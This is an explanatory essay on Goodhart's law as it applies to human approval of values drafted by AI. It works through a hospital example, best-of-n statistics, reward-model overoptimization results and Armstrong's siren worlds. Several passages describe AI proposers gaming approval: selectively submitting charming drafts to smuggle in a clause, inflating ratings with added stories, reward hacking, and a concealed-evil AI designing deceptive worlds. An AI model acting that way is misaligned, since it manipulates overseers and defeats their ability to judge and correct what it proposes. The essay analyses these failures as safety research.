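# Goodhart's law and human approval of values drafted by AI

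## Approval as a measure of good values, and four ways it can fail

In a propose-and-ratify design, an AI system drafts candidate values and people decide whether to adopt them. Suppose a hospital needs written principles for the software that answers its patients' questions. An AI system drafts five statements. One would have the software give a prognosis to any patient who asks, another would have it wait until a doctor has spoken to the patient, and the rest fall somewhere in between. Twelve people, including nurses and former patients, rate each statement from 0 to 10, and the hospital adopts the one with the highest average.

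The AI system and any surrounding drafting pipeline are the proposer, and the twelve raters are the ratifiers. A draft's approval, U, is the rating it receives. The hospital cares about V, the quality of the drafted values by the standard the ratifiers are trying to apply. Nobody can observe V directly in a draft, so U serves as a proxy. Selection and intervention can each lead to a higher U. Selection chooses among existing drafts by their approval, without changing them. Intervention changes something, such as the wording, the order of presentation or a ratifier's mood.

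Having humans approve values that a machine has worked out is an old idea by the field's standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) described a program that would compute what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the result before it took effect and answer only yes or no. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included "ratification", a human review of what an AI is about to do, in its list of design choices.

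### Whether approval could simply be the goal

An obvious objection is that U and V should not be separated at all. If good values are simply the values that people endorse, then twelve people who vote for a draft make it good by doing so, and their vote cannot mismeasure how good it is.

But people can endorse something one day and not endorse it on reflection. Suppose the panel adopts a statement that tells the software to act "in the patient's best interests", and two days later a nurse points out that this wording would let the software hide a terminal diagnosis. Nine of the twelve members say they would never have voted for it had they noticed. Their considered view differs from their vote, and that difference is enough to distinguish U from V without an outside standard of goodness.

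Yudkowsky's proposal is a good test of the objection because he too defines the target by what people want. Yet he rejected a direct vote because "people's decisions are incoherent with their volitions", and expected a vote to become adequate only as people grew wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes volition as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. A panel given an afternoon to judge five drafts falls far short of those conditions. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky also doubted that he would be a reliable Last Judge, saying that if he wrote down ten hard questions about what humanity would decide on reflection, he would not get all ten right.

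People can reject good values drafted by an AI as easily as they can approve bad ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would probably have recoiled from interracial marriage, as would even most abolitionists. He therefore asked whether the past should have a veto over the future.

If whatever people approve at the moment of voting is good for that reason alone, Goodhart failure is impossible by definition, but flattering the panel or wearing it down until it says yes would then improve the values. A more serious difficulty is that "what they would endorse with more information and time" may not have a single answer. The same twelve people might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. Where those conclusions differ, V is not well defined, and nobody can say whether a vote went wrong. This problem doesn't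 seem to affect the "best interests" case, since it is hard to think of an order of arguments that would have led those nine people to accept the hidden diagnosis.

### Goodhart's remark

The British economist Charles Goodhart encountered the general problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money to help control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual source for the wording is a later reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a first-person account reposted on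 a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Many people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In that account, Goodhart's explanation is that people controlled by a measure have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also have an incentive to show that they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. If the hospital's administration has announced 90 per cent approval for its new principles, it likewise has little reason to ask how the winning draft gained that approval.

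### The four mechanisms

The remark does not explain how the collapse happens. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them simple formal models. In these models, a regulator wants states of the world in which some goal is high but can observe only a proxy for it. The regulator sets a threshold c and permits only the states whose proxy value reaches it. For drafted values, the states are the possible drafts, the goal is V, the proxy is U, and c is the approval that a draft needs for adoption.

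*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. The model is

U = V + X,

where X is a normally distributed error. A draft with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X, so its quality is predictably lower than its rating suggests. If V is normally distributed too, and the error is independent of it and averages zero, the size of the disappointment is easy to work out. Among drafts with average rating m, the expected quality of a draft rated U is

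m + k(U − m), where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

When quality and error vary equally from draft to draft, k is one half, so a statement that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. At the hospital, part of the winner's lead may come from two ratifiers who misread a sentence in its favour. Adopting the winner is still the best choice, because expected quality rises with the rating. The hospital's only mistake would be to treat the score as an accurate estimate of the winner's quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Decision theorists call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse.

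*Extremal Goodhart* is a change in the relation itself. In one of the two versions that Manheim and Garrabrant give, the regulator has learned a rule that was only approximately right in the range where it learned it. In the other the proxy and the goal are related in one way up to some value a and in a different way beyond it:

V = U + x when U ≤ a, and V = U + y when U > a.

Suppose the highly rated statements among the hospital's first few dozen drafts settle hard cases sensibly. The AI system then writes ten thousand more. The top-rated statements in this larger pool include ones such as "The software shall treat every patient with honesty, compassion and respect", which all twelve ratifiers rate 9 because each reads their own answer to the prognosis question into it. If a is 8.5, x is 0 and y is -5, a statement rated 8 is worth 8, and a statement rated 9 is worth 4.

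This can happen without a sudden change in the relation between approval and quality. Suppose approval (U) and quality (V) are positively correlated, each is measured from its average, and any one draft is limited to U² + V² < 100. (A word limit could have roughly this effect, since words used to reassure the reader can't be used to settle cases.) In a small sample, the draft with the highest U tends to have good V too. As the sample grows, the draft with the highest U approaches U = 10, V = 0, which is the most approval any draft can have but only average quality. Strong selection therefore undoes the gain in quality from mild selection, even though the panel and the measure stay the same.

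*Causal Goodhart* requires someone to act on the proxy. U and V may be correlated because V causes U, or because something else causes both. Raising U by a route that bypasses V then leaves V unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who alters the grades, so that marks go up though nobody has learned anything. For a subtler example, suppose the hospital's records show that statements which open with a patient's story get higher ratings. The correlation is real, because drafts that work through a concrete case tend to contain both a story and better rules. The AI system detects the pattern and adds a story to every draft, which raises the ratings without changing the rules.

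If everyone had left the drafts alone and the panel had only chosen among them, there would have been no causal failure, because the statements with stories would also have had the better rules. The panel's taste for stories can still harm selection, because some drafts contain a story by accident, with nothing concrete behind it, and for those drafts the taste adds another source of error to U. Manheim and Garrabrant make the general point that overlooking a cause of the metric worsens regressional or extremal failure when one selects, and produces a causal failure only when one intervenes.

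*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second agent who has its own goal, W, and knows that the regulator will go by U. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's measure is U = V + X, as before, while the agent picks states for which the product W·X is high. Suppose, for example, that the proposer wants a clause that lets the software's developer settle every dispute over what the principles mean. W is +1 for drafts with the clause and −1 for those without it; X is +1 if the prose is charming and −1 if it is clumsy. Assume that all four combinations are equally common in the pile and that the drafts are otherwise equally good. The product is +1 for charming drafts with the clause and for clumsy drafts without it, so the proposer submits only those.

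Charm is unrelated to the clause in the full pile of drafts, but the two always occur together in the drafts that are submitted. The ratifiers compare statements with and without the clause, prefer the ones that read well, and so adopt the clause. The clause can even make the principles somewhat worse and still win, so long as the damage loses less approval than the charm gains. Nobody has told the ratifiers anything false. In the general model, if X averages zero, the agent's goal is uncorrelated with the product over the whole set of states but positively correlated with it in the part that the regulator selects, as the agent planned.

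Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between an agent who had other aims from the start and one whose aims the regulator changed by rewarding the metric. They call cases of the second kind cobra effects.

### What each mechanism requires

Regressional and extremal failures require only a set of drafts, an imperfect measure and a cut-off. They can occur even if the drafts were finished before anyone knew there would be a vote. Better raters reduce the error in U, and a lower cut-off keeps the choice away from the extremes, but no rule about the proposer's conduct would remove either failure, because neither requires the proposer to do anything except write the drafts.

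Causal failure happens only when somebody changes a draft, its presentation or a ratifier, and so changes how U and V are related, which means it cannot arise from that drawer. Fully understanding the system does not by itself prevent this failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner can have a perfect model of the wind over a plain and still make it obsolete by covering the plain with windmills, which slow the wind.

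Adversarial failure requires two parties with different goals. The second party need not alter any draft. In the clause example, the proposer only selected among drafts before the ratifiers made their own selection. The first selection is easy to miss because the ratifiers never see the discarded drafts.

### What "honest" can mean

Requiring an honest proposer may not rule out the worst of this, because "honest" covers at least three properties, and a proposer can have any of them without the others.

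One question is whether the proposer tells the truth. The proposer with the favourite clause does, as long as it describes each submitted draft accurately. Conversely, a system can make false statements without considering an audience, because it has its facts wrong.

A proposer may also have a ratifier model, meaning any part of it that predicts what ratifiers will approve and uses the prediction to choose or shape drafts. It can be as simple as a table of past ratings. Having one is harmless in itself. A proposer could use its model to find a sentence that half the panel will misread, just as a good teacher predicts what a class will misunderstand and rewrites the lesson.

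Another factor is whether the proposer wants approval, or whether its training has rewarded it for getting approval. Thousands of rounds of such reward may make a system lean towards whatever pleases raters, even if no part of it explicitly predicts their reactions. A system with an excellent model of the ratifier may still have no preference about which draft wins.

A truthful proposer says nothing false, but it may choose what to show and may want its own draft approved. An honest proposer wants the best values adopted, says nothing it believes false, and withholds nothing it thinks the ratifiers would want to know. The hospital's story-adding system could well be honest. If it took high ratings as a sign of better rules and told the panel about the stories, it produced a causal failure in good faith. The proposer with the clause was only truthful, because it left out charming drafts that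 lacked the clause, and the panel would certainly have wanted to know about them. Manheim and Garrabrant's models separate an agent's goals from its knowledge of the metric, but they don't depend on whether the agent tells the truth, so the distinction between truthful and honest proposers has to come from outside their taxonomy.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Critics have complained that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that it doesn't match the others because its definition mentions agents while theirs are statistical or causal. Both complaints seem right. The category would include a proposer that submits a slanted set of drafts, one that buries a clause in an appendix and one that tampers with the vote count, though each calls for quite different precautions. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary works by creating extremal effects, by making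 regressional ones worse or by intervening causally. "Adversarial" therefore describes who causes the failure and with what aim, rather than how it happens, as the other labels do.

A case may therefore need two labels. Adding stories to every draft is a causal failure whatever the motive, and it is also an adversarial one if the proposer adds them to get its own favourite approved. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the same distinction in a footnote, where they class a teacher who alters grades as a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator and not an agent with separate goals. This can be hard to settle for an AI proposer, because people may disagree about whether the system is part of the hospital's own process or a party with its own aims.

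The other main complaint is that "regressional" failure is not what Goodhart meant. If U is a noisy measure of V and the noise behaves the same way everywhere, then U is as good a guide at the top of the range as in the middle, and no regularity has collapsed. The correlation coefficient does fall among the top-rated drafts alone, but that happens whenever the range of a variable is narrowed. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion.

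Goodhart's later work supports the critics. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean past data and publishes it. People then alter their own data, at a cost, to get a higher prediction. If the rule gives a feature the weight β, and shifting that feature by an amount a costs ca²/2, each person shifts it by β/c. This raises the prediction by β²/c but does not change the actual outcome. The model includes noise, but what Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias comes entirely from the manipulation. When costs take this form, the bias is the same for everyone, and the statistician can remove it by subtracting a constant from every prediction. Similarly, if every draft gained equally from flattery, the panel's ranking would not change, and only a fixed cutoff such as "adopt anything above 7" would go wrong.

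The regressional category is still worth keeping despite this, because noise does cause people to adopt drafts that are worse than they believe. But it should count for less, because in a purely regressional case more approval still means better values on average, whereas in an extremal case it may mean worse ones. Telling the two apart requires a second measure of V, for instance from a separate panel that has weeks instead of an afternoon to judge the drafts. If the panel's verdicts keep improving as the original ratings rise, only more slowly, the problem looks regressional. If they level off or fall among the top-rated drafts, the vote has stopped tracking what the ratifiers were trying to judge.

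## Choosing the highest-rated of many drafts

Suppose the hospital's proposer is honest and knows nothing about the people who will judge its work. It writes n drafts, the panel rates them all, and the hospital adopts the highest-rated one, a procedure engineers call best-of-n. The proposer hides no drafts and finishes every one before the rating begins, so neither causal nor adversarial failure can occur. The winner's rating will still exceed its quality on average, by an amount that depends largely on how the ratifiers' errors are distributed.

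### The winner's rating and the winner's quality

Suppose again that U = V + X, where quality V and error X are now independent standard normal variables. An average draft then has quality zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of quality. Because variances add, the ratings have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest rating among 100 drafts averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally here, so k is one half and the winner's expected quality is 1.77. The other half of its rating is, on average, error.

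| Drafts | Winner's expected approval | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if the panel made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

If an average draft deserves a 5 on the hospital's scale and one unit is one point, the highest-rated of 100 drafts gets about 8.5 but deserves about 6.8.

The hospital should still adopt the highest-rated draft, because expected quality rises with the rating, and the winner is on average 1.77 units better than a draft picked at random. Writing more drafts helps slowly, and even a million would raise the winner's expected quality only to about 3.4. The amount by which the rating overstates quality grows at the same pace as quality itself, so a hospital that measured progress by its winning scores would think its principles were improving twice as fast as they were.

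Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*. An analyst who makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the highest should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, because this choice favours options whose errors happened to be positive. With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the average shortfall is 0.85. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a passage from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

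The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

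The variety of the drafts therefore matters as well as their number. Suppose the proposer writes 100 near-copies, so that the standard deviation of quality is only 0.2 while that of the error stays at 1. The winner's rating averages 2.56, about as high as before, but its quality averages only 0.10, so the panel gains almost nothing by choosing among them.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before comparing the options, the analyst states how much their true values are likely to vary and how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule then turns each estimate into an expected value, which the analyst uses to rank the options. If every draft's rating is equally noisy, this multiplies each draft's distance from the average by the same factor k. The ranking doesn't change, so the hospital adopts the same draft as before, but it now knows how good that draft probably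 is.

If some ratings are noisier than others, the highest-rated draft may not have the highest expected quality. Suppose the panel gives 2.0 to a draft about prognosis, with which its members have long experience, and 2.6 to a draft about experimental gene therapy, which hardly any of them understand. The error variance is 0.25 for the first rating and 1 for the second. If the quality variance is 1 for both drafts, their expected qualities are 2.0/1.25 = 1.6 and 2.6/2 = 1.3, so the hospital should adopt the prognosis draft despite its lower rating. Choosing the top-rated draft is therefore reliable only if the panel judges all the drafts about equally well.

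Readers of Muehlhauser's post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The objection has some force for drafted values, but the hospital could estimate part of what it needs from its own records. Average ratings vary across drafts because of both differences in quality and rating error. The hospital can estimate the error from how much ratifiers disagree about a single draft, then subtract it. However, this method misses errors the ratifiers have in common.

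### Errors that the whole panel shares

The error in each rating can be split into two parts. Each ratifier has a private error for each draft, with standard deviation 1, independent of everyone else's. For example, they may misread a sentence or give a score that they would not repeat next week. The panel also has a shared error for each draft, with standard deviation 0.5, that raises or lowers every rating of that draft by the same amount. The statement about "the patient's best interests" had an error of this kind, because most of the panel overlooked the same flaw.

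Averaging over N ratifiers divides the private variance by N but leaves the shared variance alone. The error variance of the average rating is

e = 1/N + 0.25,

and the best of 100 drafts has an expected excess of 2.51 × e/√(1 + e) in its rating.

| Ratifiers | Expected excess of rating over quality | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
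| No limit | 0.56 | 2.24 |

The first dozen ratifiers help considerably, but adding more makes little difference. Going from 100 ratifiers to infinitely many lowers the excess only from 0.58 to 0.56. Without the shared error, 100 ratifiers would lower it to 0.02. A proposer can easily undo the benefit of a huge panel by writing more drafts. With 1,000 drafts, even infinitely many ratifiers overrate the winner by 0.72, the same as twelve ratifiers choosing among 100 drafts.

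A second panel with different blind spots would reduce the excess far more. If its shared error is as large as the first panel's but independent of it, averaging the verdicts of two very large panels halves the shared variance and lowers the excess from 0.56 to 0.30. Such a panel would be hard to find, because two groups of nurses and former patients from the same hospital probably share most of their habits of reading. Recruiting from another hospital would only partly fix this.

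The same limit applies when the ratings come from several automated measures. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest combining several proxies for one goal to reduce the variance of the error, which works for errors the proxies do not share. Researchers have tried this with groups of reward models, which are systems trained to predict human preferences. One paper cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states in its title that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

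Shared error also prevents the hospital from correcting the scores using the panel's own records. From the disagreement among 100 ratifiers, the hospital would estimate an error variance of 0.01. It would then attribute nearly all the spread in scores to quality, set k at 0.99, and mark the winner down from 2.81 to 2.79, when the right figure is 2.23. The hospital would be mistaking the ratifiers' close agreement for accuracy. To find the rest of the error, it needs evidence from outside the vote, such as the verdicts of a slower panel.

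### When very large errors are common

The result that more approval means better values depends on normal errors rarely being enormous. It can fail when an occasional error is very large. Suppose the ratifiers judge quality perfectly, except that one draft in a thousand happens to contain a phrase they adore, which adds 20 units to its rating. With 10 drafts the phrase hardly ever turns up, and the winner's expected quality is 1.52. With 100 drafts it is 2.27. With 1,000 drafts there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains the phrase, and any such draft beats every draft without it, however mediocre it is. Expected quality falls to 1.37, and with 3,000 drafts it falls to 0.89.

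With 10,000 drafts it recovers to about 1.5, because roughly ten drafts now contain the phrase and the best of them gets the highest rating. The recovery depends on the phrase adding the same 20 units to every draft that contains it. If a rarer phrase added 200, a still rarer one 2,000, and so on, a wider search could always find a draft with a larger boost.

Errors of that sort have a heavy tail. Formally, an error X is heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0, so that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that strong selection can then achieve nothing. Their theorem has four conditions:

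- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: for two independent copies of X, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x)/Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter: for some p > 1, t^p · Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected quality of drafts rated at least t approaches the expected quality of all drafts as t goes to infinity. The third condition means that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly huge and the other ordinary. The sum of quality and error behaves in much the same way, so a draft with an extreme rating almost certainly has an enormous error, and its quality is like that of a draft picked at random from the proposer's output.

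Kwa and colleagues also proved a converse. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, then expected quality grows without limit as the bar rises. Normal errors meet the condition on the ratio, but exponential errors are a borderline case that fails it because their ratio is constant.

### From no gain to harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring fraction of candidates in the same model. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is close to zero and strong if it is negative. When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as the bar for selection rises, and the goal keeps improving. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and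 the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero once the bar is high enough, and expected quality stops rising.

A negative correlation appears when quality is again uniform but the error follows a power law with density proportional to x^(−β), where β is above 3 and not equal to 4. If an error is known to exceed some large x, its expected size is x + x/(β − 2), so the expected overshoot grows with x. With a bar of 10 and β = 4.5, a draft of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to clear the bar, and drafts that do so clear it by 4 on average. A draft of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and the average overshoot is 3.6. Among the drafts that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher ratings.

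In this example, expected quality first rises with selection, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. Selecting this heavily harms the hospital only in comparison with stopping earlier. On average, the hospital does no worse than if it had picked a draft at random. It can't do worse as long as error and quality are independent, because a better draft always needs less error in its favor to reach a given rating.

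How the tails of quality and error compare matters more than the error's tail alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between rating and quality among the top candidates approaches 1. A panel that makes very large errors can still choose well if a few drafts are far better than the rest.

How strictly one can select before the trouble begins also varies a great deal. For power-law errors, they suggest a rough rule of selecting no more strictly than the top √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would justify discarding only about half the drafts, and taking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which nearly every existing panel would fail to reach. But the rule is derived from the case where quality has a ceiling. In their own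 example where both quality and error follow power laws, the rule predicted a negative correlation near the top one in 256, but it appeared only around the top one in four million.

Choosing the highest-rated draft can end up worse than choosing at random only if the rating error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet the expected quality of the selected candidates falls to minus infinity as the rating required for selection rises. Quality in their example has no lower limit, and worse candidates have errors with heavier tails. Bad drafts are rated accurately on average, but a terrible one occasionally gets a very high rating, and a large enough search will find it. Something similar seems possible for drafted values, because a panel can easily judge a bad principle that is stated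 precisely but may find a vague one either empty or profound.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in two further cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected quality of drafts rated above a high bar m is then close to m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They prove this for a > b, which guarantees that the expression is positive. When c is zero, the fraction reduces to the factor k used above, which also holds for equal variances. If the error varies more than quality and is strongly negatively correlated with it, the expression can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of approval lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point. Approval and quality are negatively correlated in that case even before selection, so selection does not cause a regularity to collapse.

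In the second case, quality is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mostly in low-quality candidates. Expected quality then falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse when quality and error are related.

| Quality | Error | Relation | Expected quality as the bar rises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
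| Normal | Normal | Independent | Grows without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform | Exponential | Independent | Levels off above the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| No lower limit | Power law | Heavier tail for worse drafts | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law | Large errors mostly in bad drafts | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

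The names for these outcomes have changed. Majka and El-Mhamdi sort them by the expected value of the goal, calling the law benign when the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak when the goal stays below its maximum, and strong when it falls to its minimum. The uniform case with power-law errors is strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 one. The newer scheme suits drafted values better because the hospital cares about the quality of what it adopts and has little use for a correlation among the finalists.

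Dependence between error and quality can also spoil the result, even when no error is heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Ratings are right on average at every level of quality. But a rating of 10 almost always comes from an unremarkable draft with a large positive error, because drafts with a quality of 10 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say expected quality approaches 0 as the bar for ratings rises. The limit should be 1, because among the drafts with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to get a high rating. They are still right that beyond some bar, more selection brings no further improvement.

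Whether real ratings have heavy tails depends partly on how people register approval. On a scale from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10, so the theorems about infinite limits do not strictly apply. But a wide search will produce many drafts rated 10, and the panel will have no way to choose among them. Approval counted in signatures or shares has no such ceiling. All these models also assume that every draft comes from the same distribution, so a separate analysis is needed when the search is so wide that its winner is a different kind of thing, as in Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment about siren worlds.

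### An experiment with reward models

The standard measurements of best-of-n selection come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which is about training chatbots on human preferences. In such training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot then gives answers that score highly on the reward model. Measuring how this goes wrong would have required a great many new human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with another reward model.

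This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed. In the terms used for the hospital, the proxy's score is U and the gold score is V.

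They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n generated n answers to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. Reinforcement learning instead adjusted the answering model itself, over many steps, so that its typical answer scored higher. To put both on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

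KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the following curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both curves the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

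Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, doubling the distance can take a great many more drafts. If the gold score peaked at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 answers, the gain would disappear at a divergence of 16, or roughly 24 million answers. So a panel that reads a few hundred drafts might pass its best point but still be far from the point where its choice would be no better than random.

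Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. Few results in this area rest on a prediction made in advance, and this prediction's success is a good reason to take the curve's shape seriously, at least for these models.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training labels helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

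### Which kinds of failure the curves contain

Gao and colleagues sorted their results into the four kinds of failure. They attributed the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional failure. Regressional failure cannot explain why the gold score falls, because independent normal noise would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score. They expected extremal failure to be the main cause of the fall, and hence of β. As selection strengthens, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true only within the range of lengths in its training data.

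Gao and colleagues' treatment of causal failure fits the taxonomy less well. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy learns to reward length, and selecting for length then fails to raise quality. They expected this to look like regressional failure in the data. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, best-of-n cannot produce a causal failure at all, because nobody intervenes. The label makes more sense for reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers. On adversarial failure, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

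The tail theorems may help explain why the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sequences with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. One test on random text was ambiguous, and a search for unusually high-scoring sequences found none extreme enough to matter. If the errors are light-tailed too, and independent of quality, the gold score should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality: whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. They concede that OpenAI's models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

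This account is compatible with the extremal label, but if it is right, a hospital should look for features that raise approval and also lower quality, such as wording that reassures the panel by leaving the hard cases open. An unusually high rating would not be suspicious on its own.

Reinforcement learning moves further from the case where drafts are produced without regard to the measure, because it trains the model to score well on it. Developers often penalize the KL divergence from the original model to keep the trained model close to it. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors the penalty may offer no protection at all. A model can behave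 normally almost always but, with a probability of about c/t, produce an answer that scores above t. As t grows, these rare answers still raise the average score by at least c, while the divergence shrinks to zero.

Collecting fresh judgements during training should help with part of the problem. If training proceeds in k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, the reinforcement-learning formula implies that the final gold score is higher by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but they did not test it. Even under those assumptions, the new rounds do not reduce the regressional part of the problem.

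Evidence from newer models does not yet settle whether the curves still hold. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports results for 16 combinations of answering model, judge and training pipeline, and finds that larger answering models and larger judges are both associated with higher peak gold scores. That broadly agrees with the 2022 results. But the fit uses six coefficients for 16 data points, and the researchers used a single learned evaluator to select the versions to compare, with no repeated runs to show how much chance contributed. They also declined to use their earlier fits against KL divergence as quantitative evidence, because they could not fully reconstruct how the data had been processed. The paper therefore provides no new test of whether gold scores rise and then fall as optimization increases, which matters most for a panel choosing among many drafts.

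It would be a mistake to apply any of these numbers to human ratifiers. In the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the gold model takes the place of the hospital's panel, so the curves describe how a learned imitation of a panel departs from the panel. They don't measure the gap between the labels people give and what those people intend, which for drafted values is the gap between U and V. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

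## Armstrong's siren worlds and marketing worlds

The best of a hundred drafts is still fairly ordinary, because it comes from the same source as the rest. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a much wider search, in which a machine goes through every possible future and people keep the one they like best. He first assumed a malicious agent was involved, then concluded that the search would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm.

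### The hostile designer

Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its makers, but they have confined it. It may only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for creating it. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan goes ahead and works perfectly. The constraints make the AI carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show. In the terms used for the hospital, it is a truthful proposer with aims of its own.

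Such an AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, one that looks irresistible but conceals something hideous. It might use crude tricks, such as coloured flashes that disrupt the brain, but Armstrong thought he would fall for something subtler. At first the world looks complicated and wrong, with a hint of something that deserves a closer look. The inspector then finds patterns that seem to confirm his own half-formed ideas about a good life, and each doubt leads him to a discovery that settles it. After years of this he feels much wiser, but the suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach.

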